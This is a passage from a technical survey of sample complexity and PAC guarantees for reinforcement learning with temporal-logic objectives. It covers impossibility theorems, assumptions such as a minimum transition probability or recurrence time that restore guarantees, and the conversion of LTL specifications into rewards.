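Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, using their own version of the PAC guarantee, which limits the number of bad policies across all iterations.

The environment has two safe states, s₀ and s₂. In s₀, action a₁ keeps the agent there and a₂ moves it to s₂, where every action keeps it. But in one of the two states, each attempt to stay leads instead to an unsafe state with a small probability r. In world 1 the risky state is s₂, so the agent should stay in s₀ forever. In world 2 it is s₀, so the agent should move to s₂ at once. For ε below 0.5, no policy is ε-optimal in both worlds.

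Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability at least 0.9, to output at most N bad policies. If r is small enough, a run that outputs 2N + 1 policies shows no leak with probability at least 0.9. In either world, there is then a probability of at least 0.8 that the run shows no leak and most of its policies are good. A run that shows no leak looks the same as a run in a third environment that has no leak at all. In that environment, most of the policies would therefore have to be good for world 1 with probability at least 0.8, and good for world 2 with probability at least 0.8. These two events exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6, and the guarantee cannot hold in both worlds. For N = 1,000, a leak of r = 0.00005 is small enough for this argument to apply.

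According to Alur and colleagues, a modified version of the proof works for reachability. They also conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average reward, because such a reward can encode a safety specification. Their theorem is weaker in one respect than that of Yang and colleagues, because it shows only that some safety specification is unlearnable. Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for each non-finitary formula, which lets them determine exactly which formulas are learnable.

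### The jump at zero

Both proofs depend on the same property of objectives without a deadline: their value can jump when a transition probability goes from zero to slightly above zero. In the running example with a deadline of H steps, the best policy succeeds with probability

V* = 1 − (1 − p)^H,

which falls smoothly to 0 as p does. Near p = 0 the slope of this curve is H, so a longer deadline makes it steeper. Without a deadline, V* is 1 for every positive p and 0 at p = 0.

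A precise estimate of p therefore helps the learner little if it cannot exclude zero. After 1,000 attempts without a departure, the learner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.003. With a ten-step deadline, this bound implies that no policy succeeds with probability above 0.03, so the choice of policy hardly matters. Without a deadline, the best value could still be 0 or 1. A million attempts would lower the limit on p to 0.000003 but leave the same two possibilities. The simulation lemma does not help either, because it needs a finite horizon.

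A jump in V* does harm only if no single policy is best on both sides of it. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if, for every environment and every ε, a close enough estimate of the transition probabilities always leads to an ε-optimal policy. Discounted reward is robust by the simulation lemma. Safety is not robust, as Alur and colleagues show with a counterexample adapted from Michael Littman and colleagues' 2017 paper on geometric LTL. In their environment, always choosing a₁ is safe with probability 1. If an estimate puts two transition probabilities at 1 − r instead of 1, however small r is, every policy that is optimal for the estimate chooses a₂, which is safe with probability 0 in the original environment.

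An algorithm can avoid the impossibility by reporting the accuracy it has reached instead of guaranteeing an accuracy that the user has chosen. Yang and colleagues give as an example a 2019 algorithm by Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger, which runs for a set time and then returns a policy together with an ε. The ε may be 1, which gives the user no information. In the running example, a justified ε would have to be 1 until the agent first left g.

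### The 2021 experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the learning algorithms of the time needed more samples when p was small. They built 15 algorithms by combining five ways of turning an LTL formula into a reward with three standard learners: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA(λ). They trained each algorithm on the running example with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until they had a reliable estimate of how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of optimal.

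For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased, and smaller values of p required more samples. A second task, reaching a goal on a grid with sticky cells and traps, gave similar results. All 15 algorithms could solve the running example within 100,000 steps, partly because the researchers had tuned the learners' settings to ensure this. The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not add to its proof. A user who did not know p could not have told which curve applied or when to stop.

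The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate as growing "exponentially" as p decreases. The proved lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. For δ = 0.1, it rises from 16 to 1,609 samples as p falls a hundredfold over the range of the experiment. The two descriptions agree if "exponentially" refers to the steps between the tested values of p. Each step divided p by about 3.2, so a quantity proportional to 1/p would grow by a factor of about 3.2 at every step, which is exponential in the number of steps. Growth exponential in 1/p would be far steeper, and the theorem does not imply it.

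### Is an event too rare to sample too rare to matter?

For an objective without a deadline, a transition that never appears in a million samples cannot safely be ignored, because the agent keeps taking the risk. Suppose a robot takes one step per second and p is 0.000001. A training run of 1,000 steps lasts 17 minutes and will almost certainly show no departure from g. In operation, the robot leaves g after about 12 days on average. It has about an 8 per cent chance of leaving on the first day and is practically certain to leave within a year. If the learner guessed wrong, the robot then ends up in q permanently.

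The objection has force when the deployment is short compared with the training. Suppose the learner makes N attempts, guesses if it has seen no departure, and the policy then runs for H steps. Compared with the best policy, its average loss in success probability is

½ · (1 − p)^N · (1 − (1 − p)^H).

If p is large, the learner sees a departure in training and makes no mistake. If p is very small, a mistake has no consequences within H steps. The loss is largest at a value of p in between, where it depends only on the ratio of H to N.

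| Length of deployment compared with training | Largest average loss over all p |
|---|---|
| one hundredth | 0.002 |
| one tenth | 0.02 |
| equal | 0.125 |
| ten times | 0.36 |
| one hundred times | 0.47 |
| unlimited | 0.5 |

A designer who knows that the deployment will be short can write its length into the specification, which makes the formula finitary and restores the PAC guarantee. But for safety, the length that matters is the total running time of all copies of the policy. If 1,000 robots each run for as long as the training lasted, and none of them may ever reach q, then H is 1,000 times N and the largest average loss is again close to 0.5.

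Another defence of learning without a deadline is that realistic environments may have structure, absent from the ones in the proofs, that makes learning possible. Alur and colleagues suggest this, and acknowledge that algorithms for LTL have worked well in practice, even with continuous states. But a guarantee can use such structure only if someone can state it in advance. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the existing PAC guarantees for LTL depend on quantities that are typically unknown, such as the minimum transition probability.

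## Facts about the environment that restore a finite-sample guarantee

The impossibility proof works because p in the running example can be arbitrarily small. A learner given the bound p ≥ 0.01 needed only 299 attempts. Researchers have proved PAC guarantees from several such facts, each of which excludes a different set of environments: the transition graph, the minimum transition probability, the time a run takes to settle into its final behaviour, and the time a good policy takes to reach its target.

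### The transition graph

A learner that knows the transition graph can solve the running example without any samples, because the graph shows which action leads to h. For any omega-regular objective, the graph determines the states from which the learner can satisfy the objective with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues note that graph algorithms find these states in less than quadratic time.

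Values between 0 and 1 also depend on the probabilities. Suppose an agent leaving g by a₁ reaches h with probability θ and q otherwise, and a₂ has the opposite odds. The graph is the same for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, so the learner has to estimate θ to find the better action. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) departures are enough to estimate θ to within ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 departures. Each takes 1/p steps on average, so the total is on the order of 1/(pε²) steps. The learner needs about 18,500 steps when p = 0.01 and about 185 million when p = 0.000001.

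This learner can use the graph to decide when to stop. Since p is not zero, the 185th departure will eventually come, and the learner can wait for it. But it can't calculate in advance how long that will take, as a PAC guarantee requires.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) obtains the number from a time horizon T. From every state, the optimal policy's probability of reaching an accepting end component within T steps must be within ε of its probability of ever reaching one. In the example, T grows in proportion to 1/p, so knowing T rules out very small values of p.

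The objective then has a deadline, and the simulation lemma applies. In Fu and Topcu's version, estimating every transition probability to within ε/(N·T) keeps the error in any policy's T-step success probability below ε, where N is the number of environment states. As with reward machines, the automaton's size does not matter, so a complicated formula needs extra samples only if it increases T. Their algorithm explores much as R-MAX does and returns a policy within 3ε of optimal after polynomially many steps.

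In a test with eight states, T = 15 and a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps, although its policy had been optimal since step 204,468. With a tolerance of 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps, and from one state its policy succeeded with probability 0.22, where the best possible probability was 0.22445.

It is unclear whether this method needs the graph. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) say in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that it does. Fu and Topcu do not list the graph as an input, but their proof assumes that the learned model and the real environment have the same graph. They argue that the learner has identified the graph once it has visited every state often enough, but a sufficiently rare transition can still be missing from the sample. They also discuss the case in which an action has always returned the agent to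 the same state. The state may be permanent, or the exit may not have shown up yet. The algorithm then restarts from a random state with a user-tuned probability, which keeps exploration going but does not determine whether an exit exists.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which knowing a time horizon cannot replace knowing the graph. The task is to visit t₀ or t₁ infinitely often. Action a has probability 0.5 of reaching t₀, where the agent can stay, and otherwise fails. Action b leads to the states t₁ and u₁, and each attempt to return from u₁ to t₁ succeeds with probability β. If β is zero, the agent ends up stuck in u₁, so a is the better choice, with a value of 0.5. If β is positive, the agent keeps returning to t₁, and b has a value of 1. Every policy settles within two steps whatever β is,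 so the agent cannot infer anything about β from a known horizon of two steps.

### The minimum transition probability

A learner that knows p_min can work out the graph from samples. The calculation that gave 299 attempts in the running example applies to any action that might leave some set of states. To overlook an exit with probability below δ, the learner needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

trials. The fact excludes every rarer transition anywhere in the environment, including those with no bearing on the task.

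*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) also depends on an assumed lower bound β, known to the learner, on the non-zero transition probabilities. Its abstract mentions only a generative model, and Perez and colleagues summarise the method the same way, but a generative model could not be enough because the impossibility theorem covers learners that have one. The paper also assumes that every action has a positive cost, which matters because the method minimises cost as well. The algorithm samples each state-action pair on the order of 1/β times, takes the observed graph as the true one, finds the accepting end components and plans a route to them.

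In a Pacman game where the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, the theory required about 350 samples per state-action pair just to find these components. The agent learned a good policy after 11 per pair. But the test runs lasted at most 100 steps, so the experiment measured success within a deadline, which a learner can achieve without knowing β.

The first algorithm to use p_min for this purpose, in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, was far too slow to run. It is a form of Q-learning that changes an estimate only after collecting enough samples to make an error very unlikely. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calculated how long the first change would take on standard benchmarks. For a consensus protocol with 272 states, it would take about 10^338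 steps.

Their own algorithm produces results within minutes because it counts transitions and uses the counts immediately. From n trials of an action, it computes a cautious estimate of each transition probability: the observed frequency minus a margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or zero if that is negative. The destination of the remaining probability is unknown, so the algorithm gives that part a value of 0 for the lower bound on success and 1 for the upper bound.

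Suppose an action reaches the target or a dead end with equal probability, and the first five trials give one success and four failures. For δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.48. The cautious estimates are 0 for the target and 0.32 for the dead end, so the upper bound on the value falls from 1 to 0.68. After 500 trials the margin is below 0.05, and the interval for the value is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The older algorithm would need over a billion steps before its first update on the same example.

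The algorithm alternates between simulating runs and recomputing the bounds, and it halves the permitted error probability each round so that the total stays below δ. Before it treats a set of states as an end component, it applies the test above to every action that seems to stay inside the set. A user can stop it after any round, and the current interval contains the optimal value with probability at least 1 − δ.

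Ashok and colleagues tested two versions for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, five of which were games with an opponent. One version received only p_min. The other also received the number of successors for each action in each state, so it could sample until all of them had appeared, which determines the graph with certainty.

| Model | States | Interval width, p_min only | Interval width, successor counts too |
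|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.0086 | 0.00058 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.00945 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 1 | 0 |

On wlan-0, both versions visited every state, but the version with only p_min could not rule out undiscovered transitions soon enough, and its interval stayed almost as wide as at the start. Over all 16 problems, that version reduced the width to below 0.1 on six and made no progress on five. The version with successor counts reduced it to below 0.1 on 14 problems within six minutes.

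Even with a bound on p_min, a run can take very long. If a coin flip replaces the agent's choice of action in the 20-state chain, p_min is one half, but crossing the chain takes about 2.1 million steps on average. In the worst case the time grows like (1/p_min)^|S|. The same factor appears in a correctness proof in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), where an error of ε̄ in individual estimates can add up to 3·ε̄·|S|·p_min^(−|S|). A sample size computed in advance from p_min is therefore finite but usually too large to be useful. Ashok and colleagues prove that such a sample size exists for their algorithm and call it mostly of theoretical interest.

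### The time a run takes to settle

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a set of states, never leaves it, and keeps revisiting every state in it. T is the smallest number of steps that gives a run a probability of at least 1 − ε of visiting every state in such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all positional policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

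In the running example with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, T is about 300, and it grows in proportion to 1/p. Requiring two visits also handles the example of t₁ and u₁. The agent reaches this pair at once, but it has to make the rare move back to t₁ before it has seen both states twice, so a small positive β makes T large. A rare transition does not make T large if the agent gets only one chance to take it. For example, if the first step leads to an unusual state with probability one in a billion, and every other run settles immediately, p_min is tiny but T is small.

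Their algorithm, ω-PAC, adapts R-MAX to omega-regular objectives. It takes the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, T, ε and δ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a threshold k, the number of trials after which the learner treats a state-action pair as known.
2. Build an optimistic model as in R-MAX, but let every unknown pair lead to an imaginary state that satisfies the objective.
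3. Follow the model's best positional policy for T steps from the initial state, then update the model for any pair that has reached k trials.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pair that the policy can reach within T steps is known, and return that policy.

The threshold is

k = ln(2·|S|·|A|/δ) · (|S|·T)² / (2ε²), rounded up.

It makes every estimated probability accurate to within ε/(|S|·T), with probability at least 1 − δ for all pairs together. As in the simulation lemma, errors of this size change the probability of any event within T steps by at most ε. The learned model also has no transitions that the real environment lacks, since the learner can't observe any. A set of states that the real agent never leaves is therefore also closed in the model, and two visits to each of its states within T steps show that the model connects them. These facts keep the error in any policy's satisfaction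 probability below 3ε. Choosing the best policy from the model can double the error, so the result is 6ε-optimal.

Perez and colleagues ran the algorithm on a small grid where the agent must visit two cells repeatedly without falling into a trap. Each action aims diagonally, and the agent moves along either of the two corresponding axes with probability 0.4 each or stays put with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. For ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, each probability has to be accurate to within 0.00022. The formula then gives k of about 71 million, or up to 3.4 billion recorded transitions across the 48 state-action pairs. The run took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal.

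The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result, because 6ε is 0.3 here. A guarantee of 0.05 would require ε = 1/120 and at least 2.6 billion trials per pair. The bound on mistakes while the algorithm runs is even looser. With probability at least 0.8, the algorithm takes no more than about 13 trillion steps under policies that are worse than optimal by more than 0.45.

Most of this data is needed because the learner has to be right about every policy at once. To evaluate one fixed policy, a learner can simulate runs of T steps and count how many settle in a satisfying set. Perez and colleagues show that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs give an estimate within 2ε. On the grid, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 600 runs, or 11,400 steps.

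They also tested smaller thresholds on a chain of eight states in which one action continues along the chain and the other reaches the goal with a probability that halves from state to state. The formula gives a threshold k of about 43 million, but far smaller values were usually enough.

T was available for the grid because somebody with the model can compute it. A learner that knows only p_min can use an upper bound that Perez and colleagues prove:

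T ≤ 2·|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

On the grid, p_min is 0.2, and the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19. Because k grows with the square of T, the learner would need about 10^26 trials per pair.

### The time a good policy takes to succeed

The recurrence time has to cover every positional policy, including bad ones. Suppose the running example had a third action in g under which the agent leaves only once in a billion steps. A learner would never need this action, but it raises T to about three billion.

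*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) gives an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for learners that know the expected conditional distance. This is the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that reach it. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that the guarantee requires this information.

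A bound L on the distance turns an open-ended objective into one with a deadline. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which extends the idea to games, sets the deadline at

H = 2(L + 1)/ε.

If the optimal policy's successful runs take L steps on average, at most a fraction L/H of them take longer than H steps. When H is greater than 2L/ε, that fraction is less than ε/2, so a deadline of H steps lowers the policy's success probability by less than ε/2. A finite-horizon learner with tolerance ε/2 then finds a policy within ε of optimal.

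For L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 2,020 steps. About 121,000 attempts are then enough for δ = 0.05, by the calculation for deadlines in the running example. In this environment, L = 100 implies p ≥ 0.01, and a learner that used this fact would need only 299 attempts. The general method needs more attempts because it does not use the environment's structure.

This approach fits tasks with a fixed target. If the task is to visit some state again and again, the natural target is an accepting end component, and the learner has to know where such components are. In the example of t₁ and u₁, the distance to the best component is tiny whether β is zero or not.

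### End components and probabilities as separate costs

Wagner and colleagues measure how much of the difficulty comes from finding the end components. They study recurrence objectives, which ask the agent to visit a set of states infinitely often, under the constraint that it also visits a second set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For example, a robot should keep serving customers but also be able to keep returning to its charger.

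The algorithm uses a generative model to draw N samples for every state-action pair, then builds the observed graph and computes its maximal end components. It collapses each component into one state with an extra action meaning "stay here forever". An existing algorithm for average rewards can then solve the remaining problem of reaching the right components.

The analysis uses two quantities. B is the largest expected time before a run settles, over all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. The other, written here as p_in, is the smallest non-zero probability of a transition inside a maximal end component. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

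1/p_in + B/ε²

samples per pair. The second term is the cost of estimating probabilities. In the example with θ, B is 1/p, which gives the 1/(pε²) found above. The first term is the cost of finding the end components, and it does not depend on ε. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on either term. For pure reachability, where the targets are known and permanent, the first term disappears.

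A small p_in is thus a separate obstacle, but when p_in is moderate, few samples are enough to find the components. In an environment the size of Perez and colleagues' grid, with 12 states, 4 actions and p_in = 0.2, 47 samples per pair reveal every internal transition with probability at least 95 per cent. Wagner and colleagues also restate Voloshin and colleagues' bound for the unconstrained case as 1/p_min + |S|²·B/ε⁴ per pair. The new bound removes the factor |S|², improves the dependence on ε, and depends on rare transitions only if they lie inside an end component.

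A learner with some data could also plan for every environment consistent with that data. A robust MDP gives each state-action pair a set of possible transition distributions instead of a single one, and an adversary picks from the set at every step. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the exact probability with which an optimal policy satisfies an omega-regular objective against this adversary. Earlier work could only decide whether the agent can guarantee success with probability 1, or with some positive probability. The method covers any set of distributions described by linear inequalities, including an interval around each observed transition frequency. It evaluates a fixed policy in polynomial time and then improves the policy step by step until it is optimal.

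Suppose the learner knows that the agent moves from g to h with a probability between 0.004 and 0.006 per step, and from g to q with a probability in the same range. The adversary picks 0.004 for h and 0.006 for q, so the guaranteed value is 0.4. But if the range for h starts at zero, the adversary picks zero and the guaranteed value is 0, however narrow the range. The learner in the running example still has a lower bound of zero after 1,000 attempts without a departure. Robust planning can use approximate probabilities, but someone must still specify which transitions are possible.

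### Where a user could get these facts

A learner must be given these facts, because it cannot establish any of them from a bounded number of samples in every environment. If it could, it would be able to run the matching algorithm afterwards, which would contradict the impossibility theorem. A learner can guess smaller and smaller values of p_min in stages, but it never finds out when its guess has become small enough.

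Users sometimes have a source for p_min. Ashok and colleagues point out that chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and that a program can extract p_min from a model written in the language of the PRISM model checker without building the state space. A program can do the same for many simulators, because their code lists the random events. In a physical environment, few users could be sure that the bound holds even for the rarest event, such as a wheel jamming.

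A floor plan or a machine's design may provide the graph, but the graph must also include unintended transitions. Some shields that block unsafe actions during learning also assume that the graph is known.

The time measures are harder to obtain directly. Ashok and colleagues note that computing a mixing time is at least as hard as the verification problem it is meant to help solve. Fu and Topcu suggest either estimating an upper bound on T or starting at T = 1 and increasing it, but with the second option the learner cannot test whether T is long enough. The conditional distance is easier to judge because it describes competent performance. Someone who runs a warehouse may know that a successful delivery takes about ten minutes without knowing any transition probabilities.

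The facts also differ in what happens when they are wrong. If a user overstates p_min in the running example, the learner will probably finish its trials before the agent has left g. An algorithm that relies on the bound then classifies g as an end component without a target and gives it a value of exactly 0, although the true value is 1. Nothing in the output indicates the error. If a user underestimates the conditional distance L, the finite-horizon learner still returns a policy nearly optimal for reaching the target within H steps, because that guarantee doesn't depend on L. The user loses only the assurance that the policy is also nearly optimal without the deadline.

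## Turning a specification into a reward before the model is known

Most algorithms with finite-sample guarantees build a model of the environment and search it for end components. Many practical learners instead turn the specification into a reward and, without building a model, pass it to a standard algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates a value for each state-action pair and updates its estimates after every step. A planner does something similar when it gives the accepting end components a value of 1 and maximises the probability of reaching them, but it finds those components first. A learner has to fix its reward before it knows the transitions, so the same reward must lead to the right policy in every environment it might be in.

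### A slow route that always succeeds

Standard algorithms usually maximise discounted reward. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a reward of 1 for reaching the target is then worth γ^k in a run that first reaches it at step k. Suppose an agent has two routes to a goal. One takes a single step and succeeds with probability 0.9. The other takes 20 steps and always succeeds, so it is the better choice for the specification F goal. With γ = 0.99, however, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the long one 0.99^20 = 0.818. Maximising discounted reward therefore selects the worse route, and more data will not correct this, because these are the exact discounted values.

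The learner chooses correctly only if γ^20 is greater than 0.9γ, which means γ above about 0.9945. A longer route needs a larger γ:

| Length of the certain route (steps) | γ must exceed | 1/(1 − γ) at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9945 | 181 |
| 200 | 0.99947 | 1,889 |
| 2,000 | 0.999947 | about 19,000 |

The learner doesn't know the length in advance, and the length may be random. If the certain route reaches the goal with probability p at each step, as in the running example, γ must exceed 1 − p/(9(1 − p)), which is 0.9989 for p = 0.01 and 0.99999989 for p = 0.000001. No γ below 1 is large enough for every p. Choosing γ very close to 1 as a precaution also loosens the simulation lemma's error bounds, which grow with 1/(1 − γ).

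### No discounted reward works for every environment

Alur and colleagues show that a more elaborate reward does not avoid the problem. Their argument uses the notion of a specification translation, a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, initial state, labelling function and specification, but not P, and returns a new specification. A translation preserves optimality if, for every possible P, every policy that is optimal for the new specification is also optimal for the original one.

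They prove that no such translation exists from reachability to discounted reward, even if a reward machine gives the reward. The proof considers an arbitrary reward machine and an arbitrary γ, and uses the four-state environment from the first section. In that environment, a₁ leads to the target s₁ or the dead end s₃, and a₂ leads to s₂, from which the agent reaches s₁ with probability ε at each step.

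1. Let a₁ always succeed and let ε be zero. Action a₁ is then the right choice, so it must earn more discounted reward than a₂, by some margin m.
2. Choose a step t so late that all the rewards after it add up to at most m/2.
3. Now make ε positive, but so small that the agent almost certainly spends the first t steps in s₂, and lower the success probability of a₁ to just below 1. Action a₂ has become the right choice, because it succeeds with probability 1. But its first t steps look almost the same as before, and the later ones add too little to make up the margin, so a₁ still earns more.

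The proof does not rely on reward machines having finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues note that a small modification gives the same result for safety.

### Changing the environment as well as the reward

A translation leaves the environment as it is. Alur and colleagues also define a sampling-based reduction, which can replace the environment with a new one if the learner can simulate the new one without knowing P. Each new state contains a state of the original environment. At each step, the new simulator either moves without touching the original environment, with a probability that does not depend on P, or picks an original action a, calls step(a) and adds its own information to the result. Another function converts policies for the new environment back into policies for the original.

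The product MDP is one example, and another handles discount factors γ(s) that vary by state. The new simulator uses the largest factor, γ_max, in every state, and at each step from s it sends the agent to a final state with value zero with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. With the rewards adjusted, every policy keeps its original value.

A learner usually finds a policy that is only close to optimal, so a reduction needs to do more than preserve optimal policies. Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if, for every environment and every ε, there is an ε′ such that any ε′-optimal policy in the new environment converts to an ε-optimal policy in the original. They prove that no robust reduction exists from safety or reachability to discounted reward.

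The argument starts from their earlier counterexample for safety, in which two environments, M and M′, differ by at most r in their transition probabilities, yet every policy that is optimal in M′ is certain to fail in M. A reduction does not receive the transition probabilities P, so it gives both environments the same new states and the same reward, and the two new environments also differ by at most r. Discounted reward is insensitive to such small differences, so for small enough r, the best policy for the environment built from M′ is nearly optimal in the one built from M. If the reduction were robust, this policy would convert to one nearly optimal in M. But the converted policy also has to be optimal in M′, so it fails in M.

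This result doesn't follow from the PAC impossibility theorem, because ε′ may depend on the unknown probabilities, whereas a PAC sample size may not. The proof assumes a limit on how many original steps one new step can take. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reduction exists without this limit, and remarked that such a reduction could be computationally hard to simulate, because a single new step might take arbitrarily long.

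### Automata that work without a model

For formulas such as F G up, the choice of automaton matters too. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues derived rewards from a Rabin automaton, with a separate reward function for each pair (B, G) that pays for visits to G and penalises visits to B. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample on a grid of two by two cells. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells have the labels g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The agent can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. The specification is

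(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

or "settle in either labelled cell and never enter b".

Going once and then resting satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and each pair's reward function favours only that pair's cell. If the agent lands in the other cell, the reward makes it go again and risk entering b. The best policy for the first pair satisfies the formula with probability 1/(2 − p), and the best for the second with probability 1/(1 + p). For p = 0.5, both probabilities are 2/3. A planner avoids this problem with Rabin automata because it collects the winning end components of all the pairs before it decides where to go.

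Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no scheme of this kind can succeed. Their theorem covers every reward that depends only on the automaton's transitions and some adjustable parameters, even if someone tunes the parameters to the environment. It applies to discounted and average reward, among others. With these rewards, if two policies that depend only on the current state are both optimal, a policy that tosses a coin between them at every step is optimal too. Suppose the agent chooses a or b at each step and must eventually stick to one of them. Always choosing a or always choosing b satisfies the specification, but the coin-tossing policy keeps switching and violates it with probability 1. Extra memory can solve the problem. Converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton, which ranks its states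 by priority, allows a correct reward but can increase the automaton's size by a factorial factor.

Büchi automata are the more common choice. They have a single set of accepting states, which a run must visit infinitely often, so there is no pair to select and nothing to penalise. But a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express F G up. A nondeterministic one can, but choosing its transitions may require guessing the future, and a policy can depend only on what has already happened.

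Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict where guessing can happen. They have an initial part without accepting states and a final part in which every move is deterministic. For F G up, the automaton stays in the initial part until the agent jumps to the final part, guessing that the pole will stay up from then on. After the jump, each step with the pole up is accepting, and a single fall leads to permanent rejection. In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the agent cannot undo the jump after a bad guess but can guess differently in the next episode.

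These guesses must never lower the best achievable probability. A Büchi automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. This property depends only on the automaton, so a designer can establish it before knowing anything about the environment. Good-for-MDPs automata exist for every omega-regular objective, and the most widely used limit-deterministic constructions produce them.

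### Rewards that are correct beyond an unknown threshold

Even with a good automaton, we still need a reward that leads the learner to make accepting transitions infinitely often. Rewarding each accepting transition and maximizing the average reward doesn't work, because the specification requires infinitely many of these transitions but not that they be frequent. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of a run with accepting transitions at every step, and otherwise fails the specification. The first policy averages 0.1 and the second 0.5, although the first is better because it is certain to satisfy the specification.

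The paper's solution adds a final state t. At each accepting transition, the agent moves to t with probability 1 − ζ, and the learner maximises the probability of reaching t. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions gets there with probability 1. But a run with only k of them still gets there with probability 1 − ζ^k, which is undeserved credit. The optimal policy is certain to be correct if

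(1 − ζ) · f < d,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles, and d is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the best of the others. For f = 20 and d = 0.1, ζ has to exceed 0.995. Both f and d depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works in theory, because only such policies reach t with probability 1. In practice, the differences between policies' probabilities of reaching t may be too small to learn. With ζ = 0.5, a policy that fails forever after 20 accepting transitions still reaches t with probability 0.999999. The paper's experiment includes a task with two chains of states. One has accepting transitions all along it but a rejecting end, and the other has only an accepting end. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains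 as equally good, and the resulting policy succeeded half the time. With a higher ζ, it picked the right chain, though its estimate for the wrong one fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

At that setting, the agent makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) makes rewards arrive sooner by giving one at each accepting transition and discounting only there. Bozkurt and colleagues note, however, that without discounting, Q-learning may never lower any of its value estimates if they all start at 1.

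Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use two discount factors below 1. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and use the discount factor γ_B. All other states give no reward and use γ, which is much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1, γ_B more slowly than γ, the value of every policy that depends only on the current product state approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the 20-step route has a value of 0.9998 and the one-step route 0.9, so the learner chooses correctly. But it chooses the wrong route again if the certain one is longer than about 10,500 steps. A policy that visits an accepting state only once every 1,000 steps has a value of about 0.50, even though it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

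The guarantee for both methods therefore holds only when their parameters meet a threshold that depends on P. The methods run without knowledge of the transition graph, and suitable parameters exist for every environment, but nobody can certify a fixed choice in advance, as Chang and Bansal also object.

### Discounting the formula itself

Another option is to make discounting part of what the specification means. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of LTL whose temporal operators carry a discount factor λ below 1. Runs receive scores between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict:

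- F_λ p scores λ^n if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never holds.
- G_λ p scores 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.

Two runs that agree for long enough have nearly the same score, which is the continuity condition from the section on sample costs. For λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, 459 steps are enough. The learner can ignore everything later, so the PAC guarantee holds without any facts about the environment. The general algorithm again takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate state for every history of labels. When all the operators share one λ, a construction by Alur and colleagues gives a finite reward machine whose discounted reward equals the score exactly. Any learner for discounted reward can then use this machine.

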